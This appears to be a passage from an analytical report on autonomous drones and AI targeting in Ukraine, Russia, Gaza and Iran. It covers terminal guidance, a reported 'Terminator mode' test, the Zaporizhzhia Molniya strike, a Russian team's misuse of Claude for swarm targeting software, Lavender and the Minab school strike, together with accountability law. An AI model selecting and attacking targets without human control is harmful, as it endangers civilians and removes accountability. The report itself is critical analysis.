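| With guidance, high estimate | 80% | 1.25 |

The study also reports that guided missions often need one or two drones per target, compared with eight or nine for unguided ones. This is consistent with the table, but both estimates may come from the same people.

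Suppose an FPV drone costs $500 and a guidance module adds $100. Each hit would cost $2,500 in drones at a 20% success rate without the module, and $750 at an 80% success rate with it. The module would break even if it raised the success rate from 20% to 24%. An army could therefore want the software even if it doubted the headline figures. The software also saves pilots flying time.

The same calculation gives a much weaker reason to let the software choose targets. Once guidance has brought the average down to 1.25 drones per hit, even a perfect autonomous drone would save only another 0.25 drones per hit. The stronger reasons are wide-area jamming, which can prevent a pilot from seeing any target, and a shortage of pilots.

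### The cable that keeps the pilot in control

Fibre-optic drones avoid radio jamming without relying on software for the final approach. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries commands and video, so a radio jammer cannot interrupt them and a hill between pilot and drone does not block the picture. The pilot can watch until impact and change target or call off the attack in the last second, and the pilot's unit can keep a recording of the full video.

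Steering a drone through a fibre-optic cable is clearly better for human control and transparency than letting it finish the attack by itself when its radio link is jammed. But the drone has to carry the cable, and a 10-kilometre reel weighs about a kilogram or more, which leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries. The cable can snag on trees, break in a sharp turn or run out before the drone reaches its target. It also adds to the price, and every drone still needs its own pilot throughout the flight.

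A fibre-optic drone can land beside a road and wait while its pilot watches. Trench Art's *One of Ukraine's First Ground Combat Robots Was a Radio-Controlled Toy Car* quotes a man who made supply runs to the front and worried about "fiber-optic drones on the road waiting for you". A person chooses the target, which makes the drone easier to control but no less dangerous to the people under attack.

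Armies can use both methods. A cable suits short missions in which the pilot needs a good picture to the end, while guidance suits longer flights and large numbers of cheap drones. Better fibre-optic drones would weaken the argument that jamming leaves no alternative to autonomy, but they would not help a force with more drones than pilots.

### From holding a target to finding one

Terminal guidance can be a small step from an autonomous weapon because both use much of the same equipment. Another Ukrainian module, ZIR, already detects infantry, civilian cars, trucks, artillery and tanks. It can lock on from 1 kilometre away and operate by itself for up to 3 kilometres. Its makers told CSIS that their goal was a system that could fly, find targets and attack independently. Their autopilot software could already accept missions to find and destroy targets in a specified zone without communications.

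The Fourth Law had a similar plan in 2025. As the next step after terminal guidance, it was working on drones that could drop a bomb and return, recognise targets by themselves and navigate without satellites. Eventually, a pilot would only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map, and the drone would complete the mission in radio silence. The company also imagined sentry drones that would take off by themselves to intercept enemy FPV drones above a trench. Such interceptors would raise fewer difficulties than drones that hunt people, because their targets have no crew.

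To know what such software will do, developers must test it on images that were not used to train it. Avengers, a team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, built a separate set of images for this purpose, including tanks under camouflage, hidden in bushes or covered with anti-drone nets. Developers can use it to measure how often a model raises false alarms. But both armies keep changing their decoys and camouflage, so engineers must retrain the models often. CSIS warns that the models are black boxes, which makes their results unpredictable in combat. Companies also encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it, which could make a recovered module harder for outside investigators to examine.

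### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in Ukraine. Its source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut. Ten drones in a setting called "Terminator mode" cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human input. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises their instructions as "destroy anything in a given area". Pilots who flew other drones over the area afterwards reportedly saw at least two dead soldiers.

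If this account is right, people chose the area, the time and the mode, but the drones selected the targets, so the human was out of the loop. The drones had much broader instructions than a Harpy, which looks only for radars. Their software must have had some way to distinguish targets from other objects, but it is unclear from Kokhanovskyy's account, as reported, whether it could tell a soldier from a civilian, or a fighting soldier from a wounded one. If it could not, the safety of the test would have depended almost entirely on who was in the area.

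The date of the test is fairly clear. Small Wars Journal puts it around mid-2024, and the Oxford summary from June 2026 says it took place two years earlier. But both probably rely on Kokhanovskyy, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy was in a position to know about such work, and admitting to it could embarrass a government that officially fields no weapons of this kind. But a manufacturer may also benefit from a reputation for advanced technology. The bodies are weak evidence because artillery, mines and piloted drones were also killing soldiers around Chasiv Yar, and seeing a body afterwards does not show which weapon was responsible. Stronger evidence would include video from before and after the flight, launch records and the drones' target settings. Some of that evidence may never have existed, because the drones had cut their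 links and may have destroyed themselves on impact.

ZIR's developers were working on the same kind of mission, a search of a specified zone without communications, which makes the test technically plausible. But Bondar found in 2025, after the reported date of the test, that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". She may not have heard about the test, or may not have counted one trial as a capability in use. CSIS also says in *Defining Autonomy* that no country has fielded drones that can carry out every stage of a mission independently, though it thinks Russia has come closest.

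Ukraine does not appear to have repeated the test. Its stated policy is an obvious reason, but there are likely practical ones too. A drone set to attack anything can be used only where the launching force is sure it has no troops of its own, and front-line positions near Chasiv Yar could change within hours. Terminal guidance already offered most of the improvement in accuracy without the danger of hitting friendly troops. The developers also could not learn much from drones that sent no data back, because they would not know which objects the software had rejected or why it had attacked the others.

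### What Ukraine says about human decisions

Ukraine officially maintains that it does not field systems that can select and attack targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal. It takes part in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and has supported resolutions that emphasise the human role in the use of force. The same article says that Ukraine prohibits AI during the final stage of intercepting a target. Taken literally, this would rule out terminal guidance, which Ukrainian units use widely and which the authorities were bringing into official service in 2025. The policy makes more sense if it forbids software to decide on an attack but allows it to steer the drone to the target.

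Ukrainian officers and manufacturers told Bondar about a similar division of work, in which people decide whether to attack and operators can override the software. The armed forces want to automate as much of the rest as is useful, from gathering intelligence to tracking the target. Because Russia has far more soldiers, these officers see replacing Ukrainian soldiers in direct combat as a matter of national survival. The armed forces had not yet turned that aim into a written strategy.

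In 2025 Ukraine also had no legal definition of autonomy or autonomous weapons. Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for any uncrewed vehicle, or for one that can only navigate by itself, so the word alone is poor evidence that software chose a target. The missing definition also leaves a gap in policy over what counts as human involvement. A pilot who selects a truck on a screen has clearly decided to attack it, but a commander who marks a wood on a map and launches ten drones in Terminator mode has also made a decision, and might call that human involvement. Ukraine's public statements do not make clear whether it would accept preset limits as sufficient control, as British policy can.

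Automation bias can also weaken human approval, especially because many FPV drones still use cheap, low-resolution analogue cameras. The practice officers describe is therefore strongest when the pilot has a clear picture before the lock and weakest under the heavy jamming that made guidance attractive.

### Robots on the ground

Ukraine's ground robots have so far depended more on people than its guided FPV drones have. They mostly carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. They completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from President Volodymyr Zelenskyy cited in The Week's *Ukraine unleashes killer robots on the battlefield*. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that by August they were completing more than 25,000 a month. That is over three times the earlier monthly rate.

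Armed robots are also becoming common. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. Some robots cleared mines and others fired machine guns, but people operated all of them remotely. After robots captured a Russian position in 2026, RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) told readers not to worry about "real-life Terminators just yet".

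Remote control can let operators respond to a surrender, as an attack in summer 2025 described in the Deccan Herald shows. Several small robots, each carrying 66 pounds (30 kilograms) of explosives, drove towards a Russian trench while an aerial drone bombed it. One robot blew itself up and the others waited. Then a cardboard sign reading "We want to surrender" appeared above the trench, and two Russian soldiers walked out and were taken prisoner. The operators could read the sign and hold back the remaining robots, which software set to attack anything in the area might not have done.

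These operations keep soldiers out of the line of fire, but they still require many people. After one all-robot attack by the Lava Regiment, part of Ukraine's National Guard, its press service credited dozens of planners, scouts, operators, engineers, mechanics and signallers, according to Militarnyi's *Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces*. The Lowy Institute says Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and buildings and to hold ground.

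Ground robots also have fragile communications, because hills and vegetation obstruct radio signals near the ground. Crews use Starlink, a satellite internet service, but also need radio backups and airborne relays. Developers are working on autonomous navigation for these robots, which has to cope with mud, craters and debris that flying drones don't have to cross.

### The assault by 28 robots

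On 6 November 2026, news outlets reported that Ukraine's Third Army Corps had sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian positions near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) calls it the first assault in history to use only robots. The Lyptsi attack two years earlier also used no infantry, although it combined ground robots with FPV drones. The Lyman assault was still unusually large for one using armed ground robots.

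Eighteen of the robots each carried two single-shot AT4 anti-tank launchers, for a total of 36 shots. Two others had Mk 19 automatic grenade launchers, with a range of up to 2,200 metres, and the remaining eight carried explosives to detonate in Russian trenches. These numbers come from Russian Telegram channels, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Russian military bloggers had some reason to exaggerate the size of an attack they said their side had beaten.

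People controlled the robots remotely, according to 24 Канал. The reports contain no indication that software selected targets, and they don't specify how many operators took part or whether any of the vehicles could steer themselves after losing contact. The outlet links the assault to a tactic called "Griffon", in which large drones drop ground robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines and the robots then travel "autonomously" to their assigned targets, but it is unclear whether the corps used that tactic here. Ukrainian sources use the word "autonomously" loosely, so it may mean only that the robots follow a planned route.

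The Russian explanation for the failure, according to channels quoted in 24 Канал's *Тривожний дзвіночок* (2026), is that reconnaissance spotted the robots and FPV and bomb-dropping drones then stopped them. This is one side's claim, but Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026) also concludes that the Russian drones won. The explanation also fits experience near Kupiansk. A robot commander in Ukraine's Khartia corps told Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*, that robots there once lasted 12 to 15 missions but now last three or four because of FPV drones and mines. That implies the chance of losing a robot on each mission rose from about 7 or 8% to between 25 and 33%.

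The Lowy Institute cites an officer who said that robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five in some conditions. The Week attributes what seems to be the same figure to a single battalion's attempts to evacuate wounded soldiers. That rate suggests a serious problem for such evacuations, but it doesn't measure how often ground robots fail in general.

If the Russian account is right, software that chose targets would have done little to save the assault. The robots were visible from the air and too slow to escape, and they would have been just as exposed without a radio link. Smoke, a better route or air defences against small drones might have helped more. 24 Канал points out that jamming is still a major obstacle to larger assaults and recommends fibre-optic control or elements of AI. A cable would preserve the operator's view but could catch on rubble or be cut by another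 vehicle's tracks.

None of Ukraine's infantry took part, and for Ukraine, losing robots is much better than losing infantry. The corps had already relied heavily on robots that autumn, when it recaptured more than 176 square kilometres near Lyman in an operation called "Vivaldi". Mykola Zinkevych, who commands its NC13 unit of strike robots, says robots handled up to 80% of supply tasks and 90% of evacuations. Those results came mainly from remotely controlled machines doing dangerous work behind the assault troops, which did not require software to decide whom to kill.

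## The Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026

On the morning of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August, The New York Times reported that the drone had no operator in flight and that its software was meant to choose the exact target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. Investigators had wreckage to examine in this case, whereas the main source for Ukraine's reported test near Bakhmut is a manufacturer's claim.

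### The flight

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing plywood aircraft that Russian forces build close to the front. An ordinary Molniya needs a pilot and a radio link. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026), the new version carries only a camera and a computer, which handle navigation, the search for a target and the final dive. Ukraine says Russia has been testing it over Zaporizhzhia since May.

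Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times report, explains how Ukrainian investigators think the attack worked. Before launch, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. On the way, it could compare the ground below with stored images to stay on course. Near the station, the software was meant to look for a kind of object its developers had trained it to recognise, probably a propane tank, and steer into it. About six drones flew in the group, and none transmitted radio signals.

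The drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching the tanks, scattering shrapnel, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The Insider writes that it failed to get round a building near the station, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that people were sheltering close by. That evening the Ukrainian news site Головне в Україні gave the official count as two dead and nine injured. It also quoted the regional governor as saying the drone had hit the station's grounds, so the wall probably stood on or right beside them.

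These details suggest that the drone exploded where it did because of poor navigation rather than a mistake about the target. A pilot with a working video link might have seen the wall and flown around it, and might then have hit the propane, which could have killed more people. Nobody outside Russia appears to know whether the software had picked out a tank before the drone crashed.

### What the wreckage can prove

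Investigators inferred the drone's autonomy from several findings, which support different parts of the conclusion.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, and no radio signals from the group | No operator could steer or stop the drone by radio | A drone flying blindly to fixed coordinates would look the same |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | The drone could analyse images on board | It might have used them only to navigate |
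| Stored images of the terrain | It could find its way without satellite navigation | They show nothing about how it chose a target |
| Code for recognising certain kinds of target | The software could search for objects such as propane tanks | It does not show what the drone saw or chose on 6 July |

A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable would also emit no radio signals, but its wreckage should include a cable reel, and no account mentions one.

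Bondar considers the Nvidia computer the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). The code is better evidence of who chose the target, because the computer shows only what the drone could do. The computer, a Jetson Orin, is a civilian product for robots and computer vision that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it made the modules, but the interpretation of the code comes from Ukrainian experts, whose country is at war with Russia. Outside specialists could check their interpretation if Ukraine gave them copies of the files.

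The case is weakest in connecting this equipment to the drone that killed three people. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two largely intact drones that had failed to detonate. Meduza points out that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. The Insider says that experts found the Nvidia computers in other drones, and Tu.no says that the data came from drones that had not exploded. Investigators did examine the fatal drone's remains, according to Meduza, but the published evidence for its software rests mainly on its resemblance to other drones from the same series of attacks. That inference is reasonable, but it cannot replace a record of the flight, which would show what the camera captured, which objects the software marked and whether it could have detected the people nearby.

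Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a drone flies without a link, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even afterwards. Ukraine did learn some of this, but only because some warheads failed and the memory was unencrypted. Encryption would make the next investigation much harder. Russia had also tried to prevent such an examination. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defence minister on electronic warfare, found that one captured drone had a separate circuit to blow it up when someone opened the top cover.

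The Russian unit received no video either. Without a second aircraft, a satellite image or Ukrainian news reports, it could not have known that the drone hit a wall, let alone corrected the fault.

### How autonomous the drone was

News reports called the drone fully autonomous. If its operators chose the station and the category "propane tank" and left the choice of tank to the software, it was an autonomous weapon with a human out of the loop. But the American directive would classify it as semi-autonomous if a person had selected a "specific target group". The propane tanks at one station are few, fixed and probably visible in satellite pictures, so an operator who had identified them in advance could argue that the software only had to find the right place to hit.

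That argument would depend on a limit that kept the drone from attacking anything else. Without one, a drone that missed the station might have attacked a similar tank behind a hospital. The code's list of target types suggests that the drone could search for targets more generally, but the published findings do not show whether its instructions confined it to the station.

Russia gained a weapon that jammers could not stop and radio detectors could not detect. Ukraine had to shoot it down instead, which crews first did by 9 July, using interceptor drones over Zaporizhzhia. But Russia could no longer steer the weapon around an obstacle, call off the attack or see the result. Beskrestnov said that Russia was also testing a fibre-optic Molniya, which would keep a pilot in control. Meduza, citing former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, also reports Ukrainian tests in Russian-annexed Crimea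 of AI that selects targets independently.

### Why a target category is riskier than an identified object

In a hypothetical district, 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military fuel trucks. A drone's software correctly flags 95% of the fuel trucks and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 19 fuel trucks and 49 other vehicles, so only 19 of the 68 flagged vehicles, or 28%, are real targets. A drone that attacks the first vehicle it flags will probably hit the wrong one, even though the maker could truthfully advertise that the software classifies 95% of vehicles correctly.

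As with the Patriot's false alarms, the cause is a low base rate, meaning that few of the objects the software examines are real targets. If a person has already identified one fuel truck and locked the drone on to it, the software only has to follow that truck, though it may still confuse it with a vehicle alongside. If the software is searching for a category of target, such as fuel trucks, it has to judge hundreds of vehicles and may mistake any of them for a target.

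Better software would help, but for 95% of detections to be right, it could wrongly flag only one of the 980 other vehicles. The error rate for those vehicles would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

Commanders can also limit the search or have a person check the results. The table keeps the software the same and assumes that the person checking never rejects a real target.

| Search | Correct detections | Wrong detections | Share correct |
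|---|---|---|---|
| Whole district, no human check | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| One tenth of the district, with the same mix of vehicles | 1.9 | 4.9 | 28% |
| A depot with all 20 fuel trucks and 80 other vehicles | 19 | 4 | 83% |
| Whole district, a person rejects 90% of wrong detections | 19 | 4.9 | 79% |
| Whole district, a person rejects half of wrong detections | 19 | 24.5 | 44% |

Shrinking the area reduces the number of mistakes, but each detection becomes more reliable only if the commander chooses an area where targets are common. That requires good intelligence, which may be out of date by the time the drone arrives. Whether a person rejects 90% of the wrong detections or only half depends largely on picture quality and automation bias.

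The example also assumes that errors occur at random, but software that confuses milk tankers with fuel trucks may flag nearly every milk tanker in the district. Testing on the wrong set of vehicles would miss this, and sending more drones with the same software would repeat the mistake.

The base rate was probably not the main danger in Zaporizhzhia, because the search area seems to have been a single petrol station, where propane tanks are easy to find and few other objects look like them. Even if the software identified every tank correctly, it could still have led the drone to people filling their cars. The calculation counts only misidentified objects, so it leaves out bystanders next to a correctly identified one.

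An operator watching live video could have called off the attack on seeing those people, but only if the unit's orders and the operator's own judgment favoured doing so. Other Russian attacks on petrol stations give reason to doubt that they did. NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) includes a photograph of a station that a Russian drone destroyed in the Dnipropetrovsk region on 1 July. Another drone hit a station near the centre of Kharkiv two days later, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble*. On 9 July a drone killed one person at another station in Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian agency UNN reported. The fuel company Ukrnafta (2026) says that Russian attacks destroyed more than 30 of its stations in the first seven months of the year.

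### Freelancers with a commercial AI model

The computer in the Molniya was an ordinary commercial product, and developers can now use commercial AI models to help write the software. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, described a Russia-based team that had used Claude to work on software for a swarm of attack drones. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the team designed the system to select targets, including people, and to order detonation without human approval. The team trained image-recognition software on Ukrainian combat footage to separate "enemy" from "friendly" equipment.

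Anthropic judged that the group was a small freelance team doing civilian and military work, not a Russian state body. The team claimed to have funding from the Russian Defence Ministry and two state-backed technology programmes, but Anthropic could not verify this. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance work. The company banned accounts associated with the group and used what it learned to improve its safeguards.

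Anthropic could see the team's work with Claude, so it can describe what the developers attempted better than it can show what the finished software could do in combat. The team tested parts of the system on real hardware, but nothing in the report connects it to the Zaporizhzhia strike. The team began this work in mid-May, the same month Ukraine says the Molniya tests began, so the Russian forces must have had working software from elsewhere by then.

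The case suggests that smaller teams may be able to build such weapons. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said models had become much better within a year at tasks such as optimising a drone, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). A small contractor may have no testing department or military lawyers, so an army that buys its software would have to supply both.

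### The argument that nobody is responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then considers three parties who might be blamed when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot predict everything a learning machine will do. The commander ordered the mission but did not control the machine's choice. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed, so using such weapons is unethical. Other writers call this lack of anyone to blame the "responsibility gap".

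Sparrow was thinking of machines far more independent than a Molniya. In Zaporizhzhia, people chose the explosive, the city, the petrol station and the time of launch. At most, the software chose among objects at that station. The drone hit a wall instead, but that does not excuse the people who launched it. Armed forces know that weapons can fall short, and a gun crew that shells a busy street is still responsible if the shell lands 30 metres from its aim point.

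His argument works better for a different case. Suppose a commander sends a well-tested drone to attack an isolated military fuel depot, but the drone crosses a river and hits a school's heating tank. No one chose the school, and the commander and the programmers may have had no reason to expect the attack.

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, rejected the idea of a legal gap in a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons. He argued that people still decide how to program a machine and whether to launch it, even if it attacks without supervision. A commander who sends it somewhere it cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers can be guilty because of that decision. On this view, the commander in the school example must answer for the launch, and a court would ask whether the tests justified it. If they did, the deaths were an accident, as they might be if an ordinary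 missile's rudder jammed. Sparrow's defenders can reply that the law tolerates such deaths only while they are rare, and that autonomous weapons might make them common.

Schmitt's reply applies well to Zaporizhzhia. Whoever ordered the attack had to determine before launch whether the tanks were a military target, how many civilians might be nearby and whether attacking at a different hour would endanger fewer of them. Russia itself has also said that the commander who assigns a mission is accountable. Identifying that commander is difficult in practice. Euromaidan Press reports a preliminary Ukrainian assessment that Russia's 50th Varyag Unmanned Systems Brigade is the main operator of the AI Molniya, alongside a unit called Rubicon. Prosecutors would still need an officer's name and evidence of what that officer ordered and knew.

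### What a court would have to prove

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, normally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted the second test as requiring virtual certainty, so recklessness is generally not enough.

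Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But by the other accounts they also selected a petrol station, and the statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against a civilian object. To prove that charge, a prosecutor would have to show that the commander meant to attack the station and knew the facts that made it civilian. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to kill Bubynets, or reconstruct how the software chose a tank. In 2024, the court used this provision to issue arrest warrants for senior Russian commanders over strikes on Ukraine's power grid.

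The defence might answer that army vehicles refuelled at the station, which could make it a military target. The prosecutor would then have to rely on a different crime that is harder to prove, launching an attack knowing that the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive. Without a video link, no one could show that the commander saw people at the station just before the explosion, though the commander would have known at launch that petrol stations in a city have customers.

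The requirement of intent leaves a larger gap for a commander who carelessly uses an unreliable weapon against a lawful target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz is probably right that the court would be unlikely to convict someone whose drone killed unforeseeably while out of contact. One possible remedy is to accept recklessness in place of intent. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did so in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo and held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. That standard would cover a commander who ignored poor test results, but not one who had good reason to trust the weapon.

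### Making states and companies pay

Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable obligations for states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. Neither would depend on proving what one person intended.

Under the law of war, a state is already responsible for everything its armed forces do and owes compensation for their violations. Ukraine would have to show that Russian forces launched the drone and that the attack was unlawful, but it would not need to identify the officer in charge. The Council of Europe has created a register of claims against Russia for damage, loss and injury from the invasion, but getting Russia to pay is difficult. New obligations would be most useful where the present rules make a violation hard to prove. For example, they could require a state to keep launch records and test results, and count missing records against it.

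Company liability is harder to establish because several companies and developers may have contributed to the drone. The Russian state arms group Rostec has offered the Molniya for export, according to Euromaidan Press. Beskrestnov told NV that Russia's autonomous drones usually use YOLOv5, a publicly available neural network for recognising objects. Nvidia made the computer. The Russian manufacturer and the people who adapted the software for attacks are most obviously responsible, but foreign courts will struggle to reach them.

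Although Nvidia is easier to sue, its fault is harder to establish. It told The New York Times that it does not sell the modules in Russia and cannot track each one after resale. In 2025, after Ukraine found the same computer in an earlier Russian drone, Nvidia said it would cut off any distributor that violated American export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. If the law made Nvidia liable for every misuse regardless of fault, the programmers who published YOLOv5 could also be liable, as could Anthropic for work its model did before the company banned the accounts.

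A narrower rule could make sellers liable if they knew, or ignored clear signs, that their products were going to a weapons maker. Markings on the hardware would help enforce it. In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile and published markings that dated it to March 2025, after the West had imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia. Investigators might use such markings and sales records to trace a module through its distributors to the first one that should have refused the order.

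## Human approval of targets proposed by software in Gaza and Iran

In Zaporizhzhia, people apparently chose a petrol station and left software to find the object to hit. In Gaza and Iran, the Israeli and American armed forces have used software much earlier in the attack, to search intelligence and propose people or places to strike. A person approves or rejects each proposal, and a crewed aircraft, a drone or a missile carries out the attack. The software is therefore not an autonomous weapon, and the human is in the loop.

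Human reviewers can still approve targets with little scrutiny, because they have less time for each proposal as the number of proposals grows. Ten officers who each work eight hours have an average of 48 minutes for each of 100 proposals, but less than five minutes for each of 1,000. Software can increase the number of proposals overnight, while an army needs months to train more reviewers. Just Security warns that hurried reviewers are also more prone to automation bias.

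### Twenty seconds per name

The Israeli army used a program called Lavender to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. The program marked as many as 37,000 people, including low-ranking members, and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with such software, according to Progressive Hub.

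Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had marked someone. In the investigation, quoted by Longreads (2024), one source said they usually spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male, and called the reviewers a "rubber stamp".

The table shows how much work it would take to review all 37,000 names at different speeds, assuming eight-hour days.

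| Time per name | Total work | Days for 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 0.26 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 4 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 46 |

A hundred reviewers, spending an hour on each name, could have checked the whole list in about six and a half weeks. If the officers' account is right, the reviews were short because of choices about staffing and pace, not because the software required it.

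Lavender was wrong about 10% of the people it marked, according to the investigation as reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Abraham's sources said this figure came from a manual check of several hundred randomly chosen names. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Confirming that a target was male would reveal the error if the program had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a man who shared a militant's name.

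The army's rules probably mattered more than these mistakes. The officers said the army permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a low-level Hamas member and as many as 100 for a commander, according to Nordot. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when marked people returned home, often to their families, as The Conversation reports. If 100 attacks on homes each killed the marked man and five civilian relatives, a 10% error rate would mean 510 civilian deaths, including ten men marked by mistake. With no errors, there would still be 500. People decided to bomb homes and how many deaths to accept, and better software would not have changed those decisions.

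A fixed ceiling is also hard to reconcile with proportionality, which commanders must judge attack by attack.

### What Israel disputes

The Israeli military replied that the computer's output was only advisory and that people still made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. It also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviewed targets carefully before strikes, according to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of a CNN report. It described the system to the Guardian as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

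These accounts agree that a person approved each target, but they differ on whether the approval involved any real checking and whether the software picked out suspects or only organised information about them. The officers had direct knowledge and described practices that could reflect badly on themselves, but they were anonymous and spoke mainly about the early part of the war. The many articles about Lavender add little confirmation, since most of them repeat Abraham's findings, and +972 had also shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). Israel has not published logs of how long each reviewer spent and how many names they rejected, though such logs would do much to settle the matter.

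In an experiment in *Black Box Warfare*, Israeli military personnel were averse to a targeting program's advice. This probably reflects mainly what people prefer when they are free to disagree, so it does not necessarily contradict the officers, who said their superiors had given sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists in Gaza.

### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American part, Operation Epic Fury, relied on the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and runs on software from the American company Palantir. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior officials said the system identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons to attack them.

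Maven combines surveillance and other intelligence, marks possible targets and moves them into a "workflow" for commanders to consider. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in a video described by KTVZ that staff previously did this across eight or nine separate systems. Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted by Newswav.

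O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's rate averages one target every 86 seconds. This doesn't measure the time spent on each approval, because many people worked in parallel and officials had prepared some targets over several years.

Stanley told Congress in May that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same testimony, *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Stanley also reported that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures presumably cover different steps. Neither measures how long a person considered a target, which is the number that matters most for human control.

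The harder job for targets prepared before the war was confirming that their files were still correct. The military reportedly added hundreds of locations to its lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, and some of the intelligence was several years old.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers dead, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore).

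The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of the same compound. Satellite images showed that Iran had separated the school from the base years earlier, according to The Washington Post (2026). In March, The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reported that a preliminary American military investigation had found the United States responsible. Central Command, Cooper's headquarters, had created the target coordinates from outdated information, according to Cohen and colleagues. Investigators did not yet fully understand how Central Command had received the old data.

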